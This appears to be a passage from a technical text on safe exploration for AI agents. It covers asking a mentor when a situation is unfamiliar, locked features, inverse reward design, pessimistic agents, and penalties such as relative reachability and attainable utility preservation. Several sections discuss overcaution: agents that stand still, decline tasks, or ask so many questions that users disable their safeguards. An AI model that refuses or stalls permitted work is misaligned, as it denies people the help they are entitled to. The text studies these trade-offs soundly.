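The robot divides the scale into 10,000 small ranges. It asks the mentor about the first vase whose weight falls into a given range, then repeats the answer for every later vase in that range. Once it has used a range 100 times, it splits the range in half and asks again in any half where it has not yet asked about a vase.

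The robot needs to split ranges because the weight at which the mentor switches hands may lie inside one, so that no single answer is right for the whole range. If *L* is 1, a mistake in that range adds a risk of at most 0.0001. But if most of the vases weighed about that much, a million such risks could add up to 100, which makes catastrophe nearly certain. By asking again in smaller and smaller ranges, the robot keeps the total low.

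The robot asks at most 50,000 questions over a million vases, in whatever order they arrive, and its regret is at most 0.04. Starting with about 32,000 ranges instead raises the limit on questions to 158,000 and lowers the limit on regret to 0.004. These limits include all the constants, which is rare for results of this kind.

### Following a learned policy and asking when far from home

Most situations have more than one relevant feature. The general algorithm combines a learned policy, which proposes actions, with a rule for when to distrust it. In each round, the version in Plaut and colleagues works as follows:

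1. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight. They vote on what the mentor would do, and the agent draws a proposed action from the result.
2. The agent finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance to that situation is more than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor shows, and records it.
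4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.
5. In a small random share of rounds, the agent also asks in order to learn, and reduces the weight of the candidates that disagreed with the mentor.

In step 2, a situation is familiar only with respect to the proposed action. Suppose the robot has often seen its mentor walk round vases and push boxes. If it then proposes to push a vase, it looks for the closest case in which the mentor pushed something and ignores every case of walking round a vase.

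The learned policy makes few mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk from each one. When the agent acts alone, it takes an action that the mentor took in a situation no more than ε away, so it adds a risk of at most *L*ε. Its total extra risk is therefore at most *L*ε multiplied by the number of rounds in which its policy was wrong.

This works only if the candidates include the mentor's policy and are not too varied. A standard measure of variety is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules with a single cut-off, such as "use two hands above this weight", have a VC dimension of 1. In the environment with *f* sections, the candidates must include a policy for every combination of coin tosses, so their VC dimension is *f*, which grows without limit.

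If the candidates have a limited VC dimension, the theorem also requires that no set of situations come up more than a fixed number of times as often as it would under some baseline. Otherwise, an opponent who chose each situation after seeing the agent's previous answers could keep picking the hardest case. The theorem covers such opponents if the candidates have a limited *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that counts how many mistakes such an opponent can force. Single cut-offs have an unlimited Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always choose a weight between the highest known to need one hand and the lowest known to need two. The method of splitting ranges still handles them, so the theorem doesn't cover every case in which asking for help works.

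### What the guarantee is worth

In *n* dimensions, where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation, Plaut and colleagues set ε to *T* to the power −1/(*n* + 1). Regret then grows no faster than *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), and the number of questions no faster than *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), apart from constants and logarithms. An earlier version of the algorithm had the exponents −1/(2*n* + 1) for regret and (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) for questions. For a million rounds, ignoring the constants and logarithms, the formulas give these values:

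| Dimensions | Earlier version: questions | Earlier version: regret | Current version: questions | Current version: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 0.14 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The current version asks fewer questions in return for slightly more regret. In one dimension, either version would spare the mentor from answering questions in most rounds. In ten dimensions, the agent asks in more than half of the rounds, and the formula still allows it to be 50 percentage points less safe than its mentor. An agent that asked every time would ask less than twice as many questions and have no regret.

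The number of questions grows so fast because the agent must cover the space of situations with answers. Ten evenly spaced answers leave gaps of about 0.1 along a line of length 1, but the same spacing in ten dimensions requires about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. By the current formula, an agent in ten dimensions would have to run for about 10⁴⁴ rounds before it needed to ask in only 1 percent of them. These are upper limits for difficult cases, and a real agent may need far fewer questions if its situations fall into a few familiar groups, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

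### When actions change what happens next

The result so far assumes that the agent's actions don't affect which situations it meets. But a robot that locks itself in a room will meet only that room from then on, so it may avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. Plaut and colleagues therefore extend the result to environments where actions can permanently cut the agent off from other states and nobody resets it to the start. The agent now has to earn nearly as much reward as its mentor, while still asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

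Regret in this setting is the reward the mentor would earn on the mentor's own path minus the reward the agent earns on its path. It therefore counts the reward an agent loses by ending up in Hell, whereas measures that judge the agent only from its current state give it a perfect score there.

Plaut and colleagues prove the result in three steps, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

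The first step is to take a learner that normally gets the right answer after every round and give it answers in only a random sample of rounds. Its expected number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to how much rarer the answers become. For example, a learner that makes at most five mistakes when it gets every answer makes at most about 100 on average when it gets one in 20.

With the distance rule added, the learner still makes mistakes, but only in situations close to one where the mentor took the same action. These mistakes do little harm, so the learner avoids catastrophe.

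The last step leaves the agent unchanged and shows that an agent with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns a high reward. The guarantee has to hold for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization, and the agent never finds out which set applies. The payoff could be the chance of moving to one of the places where the mentor does useful work. An agent that is nearly as good as the mentor on every such payoff must therefore end up in such places about as often as the mentor does. A robot that stands still may avoid every catastrophe and earn nothing, but it would not meet this guarantee because it would not reach those places often enough.

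The lost reward is at most the extra risk multiplied by *T* + 1, because an agent that makes a mistake in an early round can lose all the reward it would have earned afterwards. In one dimension and over a million rounds, an extra risk of 0.03 limits the loss to about 32,000 units of reward, again leaving out constants and logarithms. That is 0.03 per round, and the agent can earn at most 1 per round. In ten dimensions, the limit is about 0.53 per round.

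Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can, in principle, earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unlimited environment with irreversible errors and no resets. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, so the mentor has to supply everything it learns.

### Hearing the answer before acting

In the usual theory of learning from selected questions, the agent is told the right action only after it has chosen one. This is harmless when the agent is only predicting something, such as whether an email is spam, and can do better next time. The first of the three steps works this way.

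The agent needs the answer before it can take the other two steps. If the robot asked for help beside the heirloom but had to act before the mentor replied, it would still be guessing, and the reply would help only with the next heirloom, as disapproval after the act does. So the agent has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar, stop, and wait. A robot can usually do that beside a vase, but a car at full speed may have no safe way to wait. The model also leaves out the time a mentor needs to respond.

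The random questions that train the agent's policy don't need answers in the current round, so the mentor could answer them in the evening.

### Delegating to an adviser

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already reached a similar conclusion for a simpler kind of environment. The paper studies agents that have to avoid *traps*. A trap is a state that, once entered, makes the agent's losses keep growing in proportion to time. Algorithms with good guarantees in sufficiently general environments usually explore at random, and Kosoy points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

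Kosoy's agent can hand over a round to an adviser and observe what they do and what happens. The adviser needs to meet only two conditions. They must never enter a trap, and in every state, their chance of taking an action that is best in the long run must be above a fixed positive number. They can otherwise be slow and clumsy.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and plans the best course of action under it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser.

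Suppose the robot has to get a box past the shelf that holds the heirloom. The shelf may be solid, in which case the owner slides the box along it 20 percent of the time, or it may wobble, in which case the owner never does. Whenever the robot wants to slide the box along the shelf, it delegates to the owner. If the owner slides the box even once, the robot can rule out a wobbly shelf and slide the box itself from then on. Each time the owner goes around the shelf instead, the robot becomes less confident that the shelf is solid. Starting from even odds, the probability of a solid shelf falls below 1 percent after the owner has gone around 21 times without ever sliding the box.

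The agent drops hypotheses that become too unlikely, because otherwise a far-fetched possibility could keep it asking for help forever. This creates a small risk that the agent will drop the true hypothesis and then walk into a trap that only that hypothesis predicted.

The agent can't delegate very often, because each delegation is likely to teach it something and there is only so much to learn from a finite list of hypotheses. Kosoy measures time by a discount factor γ, which makes a reward count for less the further away it is. An agent with γ = 0.999999 looks about a million rounds ahead. The bound on average regret shrinks like (1 − γ)^¼, which is about 0.03 here, while the bound on the number of delegations grows like 1/(1 − γ)^¼, which is about 32. Both bounds also contain a factor of *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32 and raises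 the regret bound to 1, the highest regret possible, so a useful guarantee would need a much longer horizon.

Plaut and colleagues list several differences between Kosoy's result and their own. Kosoy assumes finitely many states, so an agent that runs for long enough could in principle ask about all of them, whereas a real agent will probably never meet exactly the same situation twice. Kosoy's agent also has to keep calculating the probability of every hypothesis, which is rarely practical when there are many. But it doesn't need a measure of similarity between states, and it is guaranteed to approach the best possible reward even if its adviser rarely takes the best action, while the agent of Plaut and colleagues aims only to match its mentor.

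### Showing an action and rejecting one

A mentor shows the agent one action it can take, whereas an overseer who disapproves of an action rules it out without showing which others the agent can take.

When there are only two actions, forbidding one teaches an agent nearly the same thing as demonstrating the other. A robot that can only push or stop learns from "don't push" that it should stop, just as it would if its owner showed it how to stop. However, an owner who shows the robot how to stop may not mind if it pushes. This difference doesn't matter for an agent that is designed only to match its mentor.

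When an agent has many possible actions, a demonstration and a disapproval give it different information. Suppose the robot is holding the heirloom and has ten ways to move, only one of which is safe. If it proposes them in random order, the owner has to reject 4.5 on average before the safe one comes up, whereas a mentor can demonstrate the safe one with one answer. If instead nine of the ten are safe, a single disapproval can identify the dangerous movement, but a demonstration reveals only one of the nine safe ones. So a demonstration is more useful when the agent needs to know immediately what to do, and disapproval is more useful for learning what to avoid. The overseers in the Atari trial combined the two by blocking a bad proposal and sending a safe action in its place.

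The theory can handle more than two actions by giving each action its own learner, which predicts whether the mentor would take it. This is a yes-or-no judgment, much like an overseer's decision to approve or disapprove a proposal. If the learners' predictions don't identify an action, the agent asks the mentor. The limits on regret and on the number of questions are multiplied by the number of actions, so they are up to ten times as high for ten actions as for two.

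### A mentor who is safe

Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so low regret doesn't show that the agent is safe if the mentor is dangerous. If the mentor has a 40 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 39 percent chance, the agent's regret is only 0.01. A guarantee of low regret is valuable only when the mentor is almost always safe. If nobody can do a task safely, it may be better not to give the task to an agent.

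A careful mentor can also be wrong about a particular danger. The owner who approved the cleaner that dulls the glaze would have shown the robot how to use it, and the robot would have incurred no regret by copying them. Asking for help protects the agent only from dangers the mentor knows about.

The theory also assumes the mentor has a fixed policy and always gives the same answer in the same situation. People are less consistent, especially when they are tired or have just watched something worse. If a mentor sometimes shows the wrong action, the agent records it as safe and may repeat it in every similar situation without asking again.

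### A list that contains the mentor's policy

The agent must know the set of candidate policies in advance, and the mentor's policy must be one of them. A set broad enough to include everything a careful householder might do will probably also be varied enough to weaken the guarantee. A narrower set keeps the number of questions down but may leave out the mentor's policy.

Even a simple set of policies can be too large to handle. The algorithm replaces it with a finite list of policies that approximate all the others, and weighs every policy on the list. For a million rounds and a VC dimension of 2, the standard upper bound on the list's length is more than 10¹⁵. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because computing this list takes so much computation. They suggest that an initial set of recordings could greatly reduce the number of questions, since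 the mentor wouldn't have to cover every kind of situation from the beginning.

### Knowing when a situation is unfamiliar

The most demanding assumption is that the agent can tell how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Otherwise similar spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer, so an answer about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a description that treats the two spots as very different, because one that recorded only size would make them look almost the same.

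The agent doesn't need to construct such a description or know *L*. It only needs to measure the distance to the most similar relevant case, which amounts to recognising when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that it does this perfectly, although they note that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains a major open problem.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose any mistake is fatal, however similar the situation is to a familiar one, and the mentor takes the same action everywhere except in one small section of the line, where the other action is right. An agent that asks too rarely will probably never ask in that section, so it will take the wrong action when a situation there eventually comes up. This happens even though the mentor's policy is very simple and the situations arrive at random.

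The heirloom is a similar case. The robot records it only as "a vase on carpet", so its distance from the cheap vases is zero. If the robot has seen its mentor brush past the cheap vases, it goes ahead without asking.

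## Cautious behaviour until feedback arrives

The mentor may be asleep when the robot meets something unfamiliar, and the robot still has to do something in the meantime. A robot with a cautious default avoids actions nobody has judged because nobody has approved them, and premise 4 is false for as long as it does so. The box-pushing robot did the opposite by giving every unjudged action a penalty of zero.

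### Locked until the owner says otherwise

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a room as a list of features, such as whether the rug is clean, whether a door is shut and where each vase stands. The robot knows that it may change the *free* features, such as its own position, and that it must leave the *locked* ones alone. The rest are *unknown*, and the robot treats them as locked until the owner says otherwise.

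The robot then looks for the best policy that never reaches a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Zhang and colleagues use linear programming, a standard way to maximize a total under fixed constraints. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The program chooses these numbers to

maximize Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*), with *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

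Further constraints keep the numbers consistent with how the room works. No reward can compensate for breaking the rule, whereas a large enough reward could outweigh a penalty. Each object has its own feature, so permission to move one vase doesn't extend to the next. The robot therefore leaves the heirloom alone even if it can't tell the heirloom from the cheap vases.

Suppose a robot has to take a box across a room. It can cross the rug in six moves and dirty it, or take eight moves by opening a door and shifting a vase. The robot doesn't know whether it may change the rug, the door or the vase, so it rules out both routes and stands still. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, call this "trivially safe" and require the robot to reach its goal as well. If it has no route that it knows is safe, it asks its owner about one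 feature at a time until the answers show that a route is allowed or that none is. If none is, it tells the owner that it can't do the task safely.

The order of the questions affects how many the owner has to answer. Say the robot expects the owner to allow a dirty rug with a probability of 50 percent, an open door with 90 percent and a shifted vase with 60 percent. The door route involves both the door and the vase, so it has a 54 percent chance of being acceptable, slightly better than the rug. Starting with the rug still takes fewer questions on average, 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.6) = 1.8 compared with 2.36 when starting with the door, because a yes about the rug ends the questions at once. After a no, the robot asks about the vase, and it asks about the door only if the owner allows the vase to be shifted.

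Comparing every possible order takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues use a score. The robot lists its routes and the smallest combinations of refusals that would block all of them, which here are rug and door, and rug and vase. The score of a feature is

(chance of a yes × share of blocking combinations it would break) + (chance of a no × share of routes it would close).

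The rug scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the door and vase score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the rug first. It never asks about a lamp in the corner, because neither route would disturb the lamp.

A second, slower rule also considers the probability that a safe route exists. In one of Zhang and colleagues' small examples, where permission is unlikely, this rule needs 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 for the first. They tested both rules on a 6-by-6 grid with 10, 12 or 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each number. Both came close to the best possible order, which took about 41 seconds per question to compute with 14 carpets. The slower rule also did best on a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets.

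### One question to improve a safe plan

The 2018 paper deals with a robot that already has a safe route and is looking for a better one. Suppose there is also a 14-move detour that disturbs nothing, and the robot may interrupt its owner once to ask about two features.

If the robot asks about the door and the vase, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed the rug. The robot then takes 14 moves when it could have taken six, a loss of eight. If it asks about the rug and one other feature, the worst case is that the owner refuses the rug but would have allowed the whole door route, a loss of six. The robot chooses the question with the smallest worst-case loss, so it includes the rug.

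Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials with ten randomly placed carpets. A simpler method that greedily adds features to the question often did just as well for short questions, but it did worse as the questions got longer. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four features and ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly everything, even choosing features at random worked well.

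An owner may also give partial permission, such as letting the robot open a door as long as it shuts it again. In one such case, the robot using the greedy method devoted both parts of its question to the door, asking whether it could open it and whether it could leave it open. With the method of Zhang and colleagues, the robot asked about the door and the carpet instead, because permission to leave the door open would save it only one step.

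### Planning for the worst reward that fits the evidence

A robot can also work out which features are uncertain from how its designer tested it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the test environment:

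P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*b* × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

The constant *b* is larger for designers who make fewer mistakes. In one example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot later comes across lava. A true reward that heavily penalizes lava and one that ignores it fit the written reward equally well, because both lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava. The robot should therefore be very unsure about lava but fairly sure about grass.

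The robot draws a sample of rewards that fit the evidence and picks the trajectory ξ with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w *w* · φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) records the features along the trajectory and *w* contains their weights. Suppose the designer of the box-pushing robot tested it only in bare rooms, so the weight of a rug square could be −10, 0 or +10. The direct route, with six moves and two rug squares, scores −26, −6 or +14. The detour scores −8 in every case, so the robot takes the detour. The robot in the earlier example also came to score the direct route at −26, but only after dirtying the rug.

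A robot this cautious can miss good outcomes, as the figure of +14 shows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest using the robot's uncertainty to choose follow-up questions for the designer.

The robot can score a route by its lowest total reward under any candidate reward function, or by adding up the lowest reward any candidate gives at each step. For example, a route might cross one square of rug and one of tile. One candidate gives the rug −10 and the tile +10, and the other reverses them. Ignoring any penalty for moving, the route totals 0 under both candidates, but adding up the lowest reward at each step gives −20. The step-by-step method was much more reliable in the researchers' tests. The researchers think this is because the robot works with a limited sample of candidates, and a single candidate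 rarely contains the worst case for every kind of terrain.

The robot also needs a reference point for its scores. If every candidate gives the starting state a score of zero, the robot tends to stay there whenever the candidates disagree. Using the average features from the test environment as the reference point worked better in the researchers' comparison, although they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

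In the main experiment, 5 percent of the new terrain was lava. The cautious robot avoided it even when it had no label for lava and had to work from 50 raw measurements per square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the robot had to infer rewards from behaviour planned with the classifier's labels. Those labels don't follow from the raw measurements in a simple linear way, which made it harder to find rewards that fit the behaviour and to judge how uncertain those rewards were.

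### Pessimism about what an action will do

An agent may know what its owner wants but not what its actions will do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious about this uncertainty. It selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, then chooses the policy for which that reward is highest.

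Suppose a robot is about to push a box past the shelf that holds the heirloom and has three models of what may happen:

| Model | Probability | Reward for pushing past the shelf | Reward for going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is solid | 90% | 1 | 0.7 |
| The shelf wobbles | 8% | 0 | 0.7 |
| The floor is about to give way | 2% | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes its average reward pushes past the shelf, because pushing past averages 0.90 and going round averages about 0.69. With β at 0.95, the agent considers the first two models. The worst case is 0 for pushing past and 0.7 for going round, so it goes round. With β at 0.99, it considers all three models, and the worst case is 0 for both actions, so it hands the decision to its mentor.

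The agent also defers when it thinks the mentor might do much better than the agent's own pessimistic estimate. It defers less and less often, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple case where the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent does better than the mentor by learning to choose the better action more than half the time.

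The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a program of limited complexity can detect from the agent's history, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The proof compares that model with a doom model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number *c* is the doom model's initial probability divided by *w*. The agent can't rule out the doom model before the event happens, because all the evidence until then fits both models equally well. If β is high enough for the agent to include the doom model, the worst case for causing the event is zero reward, so the agent either does something else or defers.

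A useful guarantee may require extreme pessimism. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, the agent needs a β of 0.9999999 for a 99 percent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a while, so that the agent starts with more evidence for the true model. If this raises *w* to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough for the same guarantee.

The theorem covers harmless events as well as bad ones, so nobody has to define which events are bad. But an agent this pessimistic would be as reluctant to open a new brand of polish as to smash a vase, unless its mentor had done so first. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is practical to compute only when its set of models is very simple.

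### Keeping options open

Some harms put later possibilities out of reach, and an agent can detect this without knowing what its owner values. Krakovna and colleagues penalize such losses with a measure called *relative reachability*. They define the reachability of a state as the highest average of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty for an action is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with doing nothing.

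Two vases that can each be whole or broken have four possible arrangements. Smashing the first vase makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is about 0.5 if γ is close to 1. Smashing the second makes one more unreachable and adds about 0.25. Pushing a box that the robot can easily push back has almost no penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures how well an agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward it could collect on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and let *a*₀ be doing nothing. One common form of the penalty is

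λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀).

Suppose a robot has three such goals, worth 8, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Knocking the vase aside would save two moves and change these values to 8, 0 and 5. The sizes of the changes add up to 7 and the original values to 18, so the penalty is λ × 7/18, or about λ × 0.39. At λ = 10, the penalty is 3.9, which outweighs the two moves saved, so the robot spares the vase. At λ = 5, it is only 1.9, so the robot knocks the vase aside.

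The other goals don't need to resemble what the owner wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals produced cautious and effective behaviour in small grid worlds. It also explains that this caution suits an agent waiting for feedback because designers often get a reward wrong at first and correct it later, and the correction is useless if the agent has already made the right outcome impossible.

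This suggests using such a penalty only until feedback replaces it. The agent would use the learned penalty *P*(*s*, *a*) if the overseer had judged that action or a similar one, and the option-preserving penalty otherwise. A robot asked to make an omelette would at first hesitate to crack eggs, since it can't undo that, but one approval would set the penalty for cracking them to zero. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) object that penalties of this kind may punish welcome changes because they ignore the owner's preferences, and replacing the penalty with feedback would partly answer this objection. But an agent that generalized too freely from the eggs might conclude that it could break other fragile things.

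λ is still difficult to choose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions and tries to automate the choice by adjusting λ while the agent runs. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that keep an error rate near a chosen target without assuming much about the data. The guarantee concerns the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so it suits minor damage such as scuffed walls better than irreplaceable losses such as a broken heirloom. With a target of 1 percent, an agent could cause about 100 bad outcomes in 10,000 actions, including breaking the heirloom, and still meet the target.

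### How much of the task to give up

The owner of a cautious robot may want to limit how much time it loses. The 2022 method sets such a limit, called slack, which is the most expected task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. The agent first works out how well it could do its task, then chooses the policy with the lowest penalty among those within the slack. The owner therefore doesn't have to decide how much lost time would be as bad as a dirty rug.

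As an example, the car from the 2022 study could make a trip of 20 squares with three puddles on the way, one of them beside a pedestrian. The costs and penalties are the same as before. Slowing down for a puddle adds 1 to the cost of the trip and avoids a penalty of 5, or 10 for the puddle beside the pedestrian.

| Slack | Cost of the trip | Where the car slows down | Remaining penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
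| 0 | 20 | Nowhere | 20 |
| 1 | 21 | The puddle beside the pedestrian | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | That puddle and one other | 5 |
| 3 | 23 | All three puddles | 0 |

To find the smallest slack that avoids every side effect, the program first solves the task with all actions available, for a cost of 20. It then removes the actions known to be harmful, here driving fast through puddles, and solves the task again, for a cost of 23. The difference, 3, is the minimum slack. If the task has no solution without the harmful actions, the minimum is infinite, and the user has to choose a limit and accept some side effects.

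Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that needs a slack of half its best task reward to avoid all side effects, but could keep the expected penalty down to three with half as much slack. Many owners would prefer the smaller slack, even with some expected penalty.

Slack alone doesn't make an agent cautious. Before any feedback, no actions are marked as harmful, so the program calculates a minimum slack of zero and the car splashes everyone. The program can also be solved with every unjudged action treated as harmful. The difference in value between the two solutions is what the agent loses on each trip by being cautious while it waits for an answer. A car that makes ten trips before its owner replies loses up to 30 units, which the owner can weigh against the trouble of answering sooner.

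*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), an earlier paper on the slack method, objects that locked features and inverse reward design set no limit on how badly the agent may do its task. A robot with locked features will take any detour, however long, and will stop if there is none. Slack gives a better result if the owner would rather have the box moved and the rug a little dirty, but stopping is better when the heirloom is at risk.

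The owner can also help a robot that has stopped. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose *environment shaping*, in which the agent shares examples of what it plans to do and a person makes small changes to the surroundings. The owner might see that the route crosses the rug and roll the rug up. This can prevent side effects that every route would cause.

### When standing still does harm

A robot that stops while holding a hot pan may burn itself, the counter or somebody nearby. The method with locked features can have similar problems because, as Zhang and colleagues say in the 2020 paper, it assumes that features change only when the robot changes them. Suppose a tap is running and the sink is about to overflow. If the position of the tap is an unknown feature, the robot may not turn it off, and the wet floor doesn't count against the robot because the robot didn't cause it.

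The other defaults differ on this case. Relative reachability compares an action with what would have happened otherwise and counts only losses, so it doesn't penalize saving the floor. Attainable utility preservation counts any change, including gains, so it may penalize a robot for turning off the tap. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* explains that counting any change helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. Cohen and Hutter's agent gives no special status to inaction, so it would compare the worst case of leaving the tap running with the worst case of turning it off.

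Designers can also choose a default other than freezing. A robot could put the pan down on a heatproof surface and wait, and a car could pull over. Someone has to work out in advance where waiting is safe, but a list of safe places is usually much shorter than a list of possible side effects.

### Permission that never comes

If a robot avoids everything nobody has judged and learns only from feedback after it acts, it will never find out that some of those things were fine. For example, if the owner is about to throw the rug away and wouldn't mind dirt on it, a robot that goes round it on 1,000 trips wastes 2,000 moves, and the owner never has a reason to comment.

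A cautious agent therefore needs a way to learn that doesn't depend on acting first. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks its owner hypothetical questions. Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn from its mentor, who may do something new when the agent defers and so set a precedent. Neither method helps if the owner never answers and the mentor never tries anything new, but the owner has at least had the chance to end the detours.

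### Features that nobody recorded

A robot can lock only the features in its description of the world. If that description doesn't include whether the rug is clean, the robot can't detect that crossing the rug dirties it, and the rule permits the crossing. Relative reachability has the same weakness, since a robot that can't represent whether the rug is clean can't calculate that a clean rug has become unreachable.

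Inverse reward design does somewhat better, because its robot needs only raw measurements in which the new thing looks different. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless some candidate reward is close to the true one. If a robot recorded only the colour of the terrain, there might be no such candidate.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem goes furthest, since it covers catastrophes that people can't recognize immediately and that designers can't describe. The agent's models must still be able to detect the event from the agent's history, and covering a wide range of events requires a vast set of possible worlds. The size of that set is why nobody can run the agent in a realistic setting.

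Waghmare and Sufi's program treats any action missing from its list as irreversible and asks the owner before taking it. This safeguard still fails when the list includes an action but omits one of its effects.

### When users lose patience

If a task would change ten unknown features and the owner would allow each change with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that the owner allows all ten is only 35 percent. If a robot often refuses to work, or asks ten questions before moving a box, its owner is likely to stop using it or turn off its safeguards. Many Claude Code users have switched off their permission prompts. Cohen and Hutter also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the absolute worst case did more harm than good.

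Most of the methods have a setting, such as β, λ or the slack, that can make the agent less cautious, but this also weakens the protection. Zhang and colleagues instead mainly reduce the number of questions, by leaving out features that no useful route would change. They also suggest grouping features, so that one question covers every box if the same answer is sure to apply to all of them. The robot can choose its questions by a quick approximation without becoming less safe. A poorly chosen question makes it less likely to find a better route, but the final plan still has to leave every locked and unknown feature alone.

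An impatient owner may still say yes to everything at once. The robot is then free to move the heirloom vase as well as change the state of the rug, unless the owner has already listed the vase as locked. The owner can do this with one instruction before the robot's first trip, provided the robot can tell which vase the owner means.
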